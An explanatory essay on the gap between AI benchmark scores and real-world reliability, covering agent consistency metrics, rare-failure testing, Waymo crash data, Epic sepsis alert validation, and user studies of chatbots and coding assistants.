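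Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't show whether the top model is good enough to buy. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, compares a benchmark to "a bad thermometer and a good compass". It can show developers which direction to take without showing that a system is ready for use. A developer misled by a score may waste a round of training, while the people harmed by an unready product usually had no say in the test. Koyejo adds that benchmarks can also point developers in the wrong direction, and that the ImageNetV2 result shows only that rankings can survive a change of data.

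A hospital could take 1,000 of its own scans with known diagnoses, use 500 to choose a tumour classifier, and use the other 500 only to measure the chosen classifier's accuracy. Because the second 500 scans played no part in the choice, selecting the highest scorer would not inflate this estimate. The estimate would also apply to the specific trained model that the hospital would install.

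## Repeated runs and rare failures

Agents built on language models often respond differently to the same input, whereas a tumour classifier normally gives the same answer every time it reads the same scan. An agent that handles a refund correctly today may therefore get an identical request wrong tomorrow. Most benchmarks run each task once and report the average success rate, which doesn't show whether an agent keeps failing on the same tasks.

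Researchers describe repeated attempts with two measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵢᵏ

Pass@10 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can generate ten versions of a program and keep one that passes its tests. An airline whose agent processes the same kind of refund for eight customers should look at pass^8 instead, because every failure affects a customer. The table compares three invented agents, each with an average success rate of 90%.

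| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | Almost 100% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, and never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The first agent's pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The second agent's is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸ (about 0.17), or 58%. The first and third agents are the extremes, so an agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. The third agent has the lowest pass@8 but is probably the most dependable, because its failures are predictable.

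### Fifteen models, five runs each

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The agents were built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The 165 GAIA questions they used require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, agents deal with simulated customers and succeed if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 verified tasks.

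The agents attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set its temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. They also ran the tasks under three kinds of synthetic shift:

- Paraphrases: GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Faults: the test software interrupted 20% of the agent's calls to its tools with time-outs, server errors and similar problems.
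- Changed interfaces: the tools returned the same information in a different format, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

The team measured whether repeated runs had the same result with a score called outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)², summed over all tasks

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded on task t. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. With only five runs, the score overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. A task on which the agent has a 50% chance of success should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average.

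Robustness to each kind of change is a ratio of accuracies, as in the Stanford study of image models, but capped at 1:

R = min(accuracy with the change / ordinary accuracy, 1)

The formula compares averages, so an agent still gets a perfect score if it fails ten tasks it used to solve but solves ten it used to fail.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. From one run to the next, agents chose similar kinds of action but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates into an overall reliability score. Over two years of releases, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

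Some of this lag may come from the consistency formula, which is meant to be independent of ability. If an old model never solved a task and a new one solves it three times out of five, accuracy on that task rises from 0% to 60% but consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. An airline couldn't leave the task to either model, and pass^5 would be zero for both. Pass^k is more useful to a buyer because an agent can't score well on it by failing every time.

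Most models scored near the maximum on robustness to faults and changed interfaces. Paraphrased instructions still caused failures, and the number varied widely between models. When instructions were paraphrased, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading an instruction does less damage on τ-bench because only a few sequences of actions are possible, whereas on GAIA a small misreading can lead to an entirely different web search.

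They find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with rewording, but the injected faults were mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries an interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls would therefore end in an error the agent had to handle. The paraphrases were also imperfect, and some may have made a task easier. One example names Paris, although the original question left the agent to work out the city.

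Users could tolerate inconsistent agents more easily if the agents could reliably flag their own failures. After each task, the team prompted the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Newer models' ratings matched their overall success rates better than older models' did. But on τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so an airline couldn't use them to decide which refunds to check.

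Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each, and another scaffold could give different results. A language model judged whether agents had broken safety rules, and the choice of metrics was partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. The interface changes didn't include common events such as a database migration or a new tool version. The τ-bench results also come from so few tasks that one task can change accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

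Safety benchmarks for agents seem to neglect robustness even more. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 of them and describes robustness as "effectively unbenchmarked". It also compares 12 models on four of the benchmarks and finds no evidence that the benchmarks rank the models similarly.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

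Agent tasks are difficult, so some inconsistency is expected. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for inconsistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or the layout of an image.

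The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. If a model is right c times out of n, they estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only right answers:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that is right on five of six attempts has a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%. The strictest measure, family pass^4, multiplies the values for a family's four questions, which estimates the chance of 16 right answers in a row.

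| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

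The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries but averaged only 86% on family pass^4. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Some of Opus's lost points came from refusals. Without them, it would have scored 67.4% on family pass^4.

GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on individual questions barely changed with the number of times it had to answer correctly, so its errors were mostly on questions it got wrong every time. Its score fell to 92.4% because each family has four questions, any of which may be one it always gets wrong. Weaker models were less consistent from run to run. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

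Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of capability, because the models answered at least one question correctly in nearly every family. This evidence is weak when a model makes the same error every time. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and their correct answers to the other three don't show that they could have answered that one. A user with such a question wouldn't get a correct answer by asking again.

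Groups of four unrelated questions from the same benchmark would have produced much the same fall, so the fall doesn't show that rewording a question is especially harmful either. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail another, and the original questions were about as hard as the variants. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions had been unrelated, it would have scored 77.4% on families, close to its actual 80.5%.

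About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

The 86% comes from a benchmark with far more troublesome questions than ordinary use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong in four attempts. It therefore doesn't estimate how these models perform on everyday requests, or show that people are more consistent. People who tried the original questions were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, and they took the test only once, so the result doesn't measure their consistency.

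### How much testing rare failures need

All these failures are common enough to appear within a few hundred questions. For a rare failure, testers may see none at all and have to work out what a clean record proves. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that gives a clean record a 5% chance:

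(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Running 500 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. For a medical alarm, they need to count missed patients and false alerts separately.

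Repeating questions provides less evidence about rare failures than asking new ones. *Humanity's First Exam* involves 3,264 attempts per model, and if all were independent and correct, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.09%. But a model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again, so the attempts are much weaker evidence about questions the benchmark doesn't contain. With 544 distinct questions, the bound is closer to 0.6%, and it applies only to questions of the same kind.

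The trials must also resemble the system's actual work. The software engineer John Musa used the term "operational profile" for a list of the operations that users request and the probability of each. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's scans come from its emergency department, and that a classifier fails on one in 1,000 of those and never on others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If testers draw 30,000 scans in the same proportions, they should expect three failures and have only a 5% chance of seeing none. If only 1% of their scans come from the emergency department, they have a 74% chance of seeing no failures and will probably approve the classifier on misleading evidence.

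Rabanser and colleagues think that classical reliability engineering can't yet be applied directly to AI agents, partly because agents have no fixed operational profile and may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. People may also disagree about whether a correct result reached unsafely is a failure. The lack of a fixed profile is a bigger problem for a general-purpose assistant than for an airline's refund agent. The airline could sample test cases from its records of customer requests, though it would have to update the sample as requests changed.

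Even a perfect profile isn't enough to demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out this limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if testers know only that a system has run for t hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Evidence about a system's design can help, but they doubted that any available evidence could establish such reliability before a system entered service.

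### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a rare case in which a company has enough exposure in the field to measure uncommon failures. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million such miles across five American urban areas. Waymo describes its crash record as a retrospective check and says it uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. This is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's point that testing can't settle that question in advance.

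The company's latest comparison uses police records for human drivers in the same areas, and counts crashes whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% interval around three extends only to about nine, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The human rate in the last row includes an adjustment for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's advantage would still be roughly 74%.

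The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has checked an earlier part of the record. Companies had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, while people often don't report minor crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They thought 22% definitely or possibly qualified. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

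The overall figure does not show the differences between cities. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes across all the cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, but this figure and IIHS's 35% count different crashes. Waymo also reweights the human crash rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, much as the transport formula does, while IIHS used the rate for the whole urban area.

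Deaths are harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes involving driverless cars in their study period. By the 3/n rule, 50 million miles without a fatal crash shows only that the rate is probably below 6 per 100 million miles, about five times the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths. Showing that the cars are safer than that average would take about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have now driven farther than that, but the company's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

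The record also covers a limited range of driving conditions. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The mileage total also spans several years of software changes. If Waymo started service in a city with heavy snow, its 271 million miles would be good evidence about how the cars respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but the company would have almost no record of how they drive on ice.

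## Sepsis alerts and the choice of what to measure

Scoring a hospital alarm is harder than counting crashes and miles. Testers have to decide what counts as a case, when it began, and whether to judge the alarm once per patient or for each prediction. Studies of the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used machine-learning models in health care, show how much these decisions affect the results.

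Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its software. The first version adds up weighted facts from a patient's record, such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. In two Houston emergency departments described in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), once a patient's score reached 6, a warning interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened that patient's chart.

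Most studies summarise the model's accuracy as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Why version 1 fell short

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76–0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model, based on three health systems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 other sites, with more than 900,000 hospital stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

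Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But billing practices vary, and clinicians miss cases.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study by Michigan researchers, used clinical criteria instead of billing codes to identify sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. An earlier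 study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), supports this explanation, since it used billing codes, as Epic had, and its AUROC of 0.73 was close to Epic's range.

Another problem is that version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor prescribed them on suspicion of sepsis, the score could rise and trigger an alert for the sepsis the doctor already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) looked for it by evaluating the model in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays.

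| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those also made before the first order for a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the top row, the model gets credit for predictions made after sepsis had begun. The bottom row is the most relevant to a doctor who has not yet suspected sepsis, and the model did no better than chance there.

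Leakage probably explains only part of the fall in the AUROC of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If predicting earlier lowers the AUROC of Epic's model by the same 0.09, leakage accounts for roughly 0.06 of its 0.15 drop.

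In Houston, 31.4% of patients with an alert had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 7.6% developed it within six hours after the alert. About half of the 31.4% already had sepsis when the alert appeared.

The mix of patients matters too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, version 1 did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

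Even an inaccurate alert might speed up treatment. Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control reports a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in which a flag from Epic's model and a notice to a pharmacist cut the average time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3. The trial tested the flag and the notice together, so it doesn't show how much the flag contributed.

### A score that replicated

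Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. It uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first version. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

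In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had retrained Epic's sepsis model. The four systems obtained AUROCs of 0.82–0.92, about the same as or higher than the 0.83–0.86 Epic had reported.

To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold for each system at which the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases. They then calculated the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who later developed sepsis.

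| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold for flagging 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

At least 74% of flagged patients in every system did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Epic's own tests had also found low positive predictive values, of 14–20%. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would not have known to expect so many false alerts.

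The AUROC doesn't help a hospital choose a threshold either. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but in none of the other three systems. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 20 points to every score would leave it unchanged but make the old threshold useless.

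The 60% figure also leaves out some of the earliest cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so flagging 60% of the rest means flagging about 42% of all cases there.

Version 2 is better than version 1, but comparing its AUROC of 0.82–0.92 with the pooled 0.65 exaggerates the improvement, because version 1 scored 0.65–0.84 on the same visits. The older studies mostly covered patients admitted to hospital, whereas Wong and colleagues also included people who went home from the emergency department, many of whom are easy to recognise as low-risk.

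In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a retrained version 2 of a sepsis prediction model on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. In 68% of them, the patient went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

Label leakage also seems less serious in version 2. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or related tests, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they stopped counting predictions at the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to assess how severe sepsis is.

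Dutta and colleagues also applied three definitions of sepsis to the same scores. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.94 with the one used for reporting hospital quality. But at every threshold, alerts were correct more often under Sepsis-3 than under the quality-reporting definition, partly because more visits met Sepsis-3 (2.9% compared with 1.2%).

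### Why most alerts are false

A third study of version 2, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), analysed 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The hospitals had not retrained the model and ran it in silent mode, so staff never saw its scores.

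At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, meaning that it flagged 62% of patients with sepsis. Its specificity was 87.6%, meaning that it correctly left 87.6% of the other patients unflagged. The positive predictive value follows from these two figures and the prevalence, or share of patients with sepsis:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

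The table applies this to 1,000 patients, first at the Tufts prevalence and then at a hypothetical 20%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 3.3% have sepsis | 20% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 33 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (62% of them) | 20.5 | 124 |
| Patients without sepsis | 967 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged (12.4% of them) | 119.9 | 99.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.6% | 55.6% |

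Sepsis is so rare at Tufts that wrongly flagging 12.4% of patients without it produces almost six false alerts for each correct one. For half of the alerts to be correct at this prevalence, the specificity would have to be about 97.9%. Prevalence also helps explain why Bennett and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 44% for the older model, since 18% of hospital stays in their data had a billing code for sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity at the Tufts prevalence, only about 11% of alerts would have been correct.

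Before using this formula to forecast its own results, a hospital should check that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which the transport formula also requires. At Tufts, they differed between age groups. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). With the overall sensitivity and specificity, the formula predicts that 27% of alerts would be correct in the older group and 3% in the younger. The actual figures were 13.7% and 22.9%, because specificity was 67.8% in the older patients and 99.2% in the younger ones.

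### Scoring patients or predictions

The version 2 figures above count each patient once, even though the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues compared this usual method with one that scores individual predictions.

The comparison between patients who developed sepsis and those who didn't used one score per patient. This score was the highest prediction in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest prediction in the whole stay for everyone else.

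For the per-prediction score, they started two hours after admission and took each patient's highest prediction from the previous two hours. They checked who developed sepsis in the next eight hours and calculated an AUROC for that point. They repeated this every hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more predictions.

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
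| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Suppose a patient triggers an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday. The per-patient method uses only scores from the last eight hours before onset, so a high score on Thursday counts as a success and Monday's false alarm isn't counted. The researchers can select those eight hours only because they know when sepsis began, which a nurse responding to Monday's alert can't know.

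Differences in length of stay raise the per-patient score further. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. Patients without sepsis who stayed for days do lower the score, because the method uses the highest of hundreds of predictions for each of them. But it also counts a patient with ten false alarms as a single error. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the resulting AUROC doesn't correspond to any real clinical decision, since it combines sensitivity over eight hours with specificity over a whole stay.

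The per-prediction method also has weaknesses. It counts an alert nine hours before onset as false, although a doctor might welcome the earlier warning. Its results therefore depend heavily on the time limit. Wong and colleagues found that only 2–4% of predictions above the threshold were correct if sepsis had to begin within four hours, but 13–26% were correct if it could begin at any time in the stay. They suggest that the longer period suits decisions made once per patient, such as whether to put someone on a watchlist.

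Per-prediction scores can differ for reasons other than the time limit. Dutta and colleagues also used an eight-hour limit, but their AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.62 at Tufts. Their hospitals had retrained the model, which probably helped. Dutta and colleagues also appear to have pooled predictions from all hours, whereas Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only at the same hour after admission. At Tufts, both the risk of sepsis and the model's scores were highest soon after arrival, so pooling would raise the AUROC by giving the model credit for ranking new arrivals above patients who had been there for days, even though staff already know how long each patient has been in hospital. The published results don't show how much of the difference comes from retraining and how much from pooling.

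### Muting repeated alerts

Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it first appears, so that staff don't see the same warning every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

They think this happens because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm first. If an alert appears at 2 p.m. and sepsis begins at 11 p.m., the alert is an hour too early to count as correct. Muting then hides any further alerts until 10 p.m., which leaves only an hour to act before sepsis begins.

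The simulation may exaggerate the harm, because it muted the model after every alert, whereas clinicians might mute it only after alerts they judged false. A doctor who examined the patient at 2 p.m. might also keep a closer watch that evening, which the AUROC wouldn't capture.

Wong and colleagues recommend muting because an eight-hour limit greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. The share of correct alerts remained low. A hospital that measured only the number of alerts would see an improvement, but it would also need to check how many patients developed sepsis while their alerts were muted.

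The best threshold also depends on how many alerts staff can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used records of 85,160 hospital visits in New York to show that, when staff time is limited, a model with a higher AUROC can do less good than one with a lower AUROC, even if each uses its best threshold.

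## How users and workflows change the result

A sepsis alert does nothing for a patient until a doctor or nurse acts on it, and most other AI systems also depend on someone using their output. That person has to give the system the relevant facts, notice the useful part of its answer, believe it and act on it. Accuracy can fall at any of these steps. It can also rise, because people sometimes catch a system's mistakes. If each final decision is either right or wrong, then

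accuracy with a user = a × k + (1 − a) × c

- a is the share of cases in which the system gives the right answer, given what the user has told it.
- k is the share of those right answers that the user follows.
- c is the share of wrong answers that the user corrects.

A benchmark score estimates only the system's accuracy, and will overestimate it if the benchmark's questions are clearer than those of real users. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. A user who follows 98% of its right answers and corrects 60% of its wrong ones will be right 94.2% of the time. A user who follows 90% of the right answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones will be right only 84% of the time, which is worse than the system alone. The second user would still benefit from the system if they were right only 80% of the time without it.

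### Medical advice for the public

In a University of Oxford trial, people identified far fewer medical conditions than the language models they consulted. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that the researchers worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, including one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

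The models alone identified conditions 95% of the time, while people using them did so 34% of the time. The gap was much smaller for choosing the next step, which the models alone got right 56% of the time and their users 44%. Since more users chose the right step than identified the condition, some must have chosen correctly without knowing what was wrong. People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

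Healthcare Digital's *Oxford University* gives separate figures for the next step: 64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3. It places them beside the results for patients, but they average 56%, so they almost certainly describe the models working alone.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three problems in the conversations. Users often didn't know which facts to give, and slight differences in how they worded a question led to very different answers. Both problems lower *a*. The models also mixed good and bad advice, and users struggled to tell them apart, which lowers *k*.

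The formula gives a rough estimate of how often users failed to follow the models' right answers. In multi-turn conversations, the models were right 64% of the time. If users never identified a condition that the models had missed, they must have followed about 53% of the right answers to be right 34% of the time themselves. If they sometimes did identify one, they followed a smaller share.

The participants were acting out scenarios. Real patients know their own symptoms better and have more reason to ask again, but they may also be frightened or confused. The models are also old. A newer one might raise *a* by asking for the missing facts, but this would help less if users still overlooked half of its right answers.

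### What conversations can and cannot reveal

Raman and colleagues use the trial to argue that benchmark designers rely on two kinds of unstated assumption. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as who writes the questions and how many turns there are. A hospital can test these by comparing a sample of real conversations with the benchmark. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether patients follow the advice. Testing them requires data on what people did or what happened to them.

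One assumption about outcomes is that a convenient measure tracks the result that matters. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2026) of health workers who decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. Advice from a language model led the workers to rethink their diagnoses and choice of tests, and they preferred the notes written with its help, but they didn't get better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

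Raman and colleagues propose that designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" with each benchmark that lists its conditions, such as using only single prompts and treating the model's answer as the final decision. A buyer would mark which of these conditions hold in its own setting. For the Oxford benchmark, nearly all of them fail when patients use the model. The buyer would then test the doubtful task assumptions on a small sample of conversations and fix the largest problems before paying for a behavioural study or randomised trial of the outcome assumptions.

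This order makes sense because conversations are easier to collect than outcomes. However, the boundary between the two kinds of assumption is less clear than the proposal implies. In the Oxford trial, researchers knew every symptom in the scenario, so they could tell when a user had left one out. A hospital reading logs of real conversations would need an examination or a later diagnosis to discover a symptom the patient never mentioned. Raman and colleagues accept that some assumptions need both kinds of data. They also note that nobody has tested whether BenchmarkCards help, and that their split of the gap comes from a single trial. The 30 points they assign to outcome assumptions are what was left over, so they include anything else the analysis missed.

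### Experienced programmers

Raman and colleagues think that evaluations do represent deployment in programming, unlike in health care, because testers can run a program in isolation and see whether it works. A trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, casts doubt on this. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

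The developers listed real tasks, 246 in all, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to a condition in which developers could use AI tools or one in which they could not. Developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including any changes that a reviewer of their code requested. The researchers measured

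S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers had forecast that AI would reduce task time by 24%. Experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. This figure adjusts for the AI tasks having been slightly harder, according to the developers' forecasts. Without the adjustment, tasks took 34% longer with AI.

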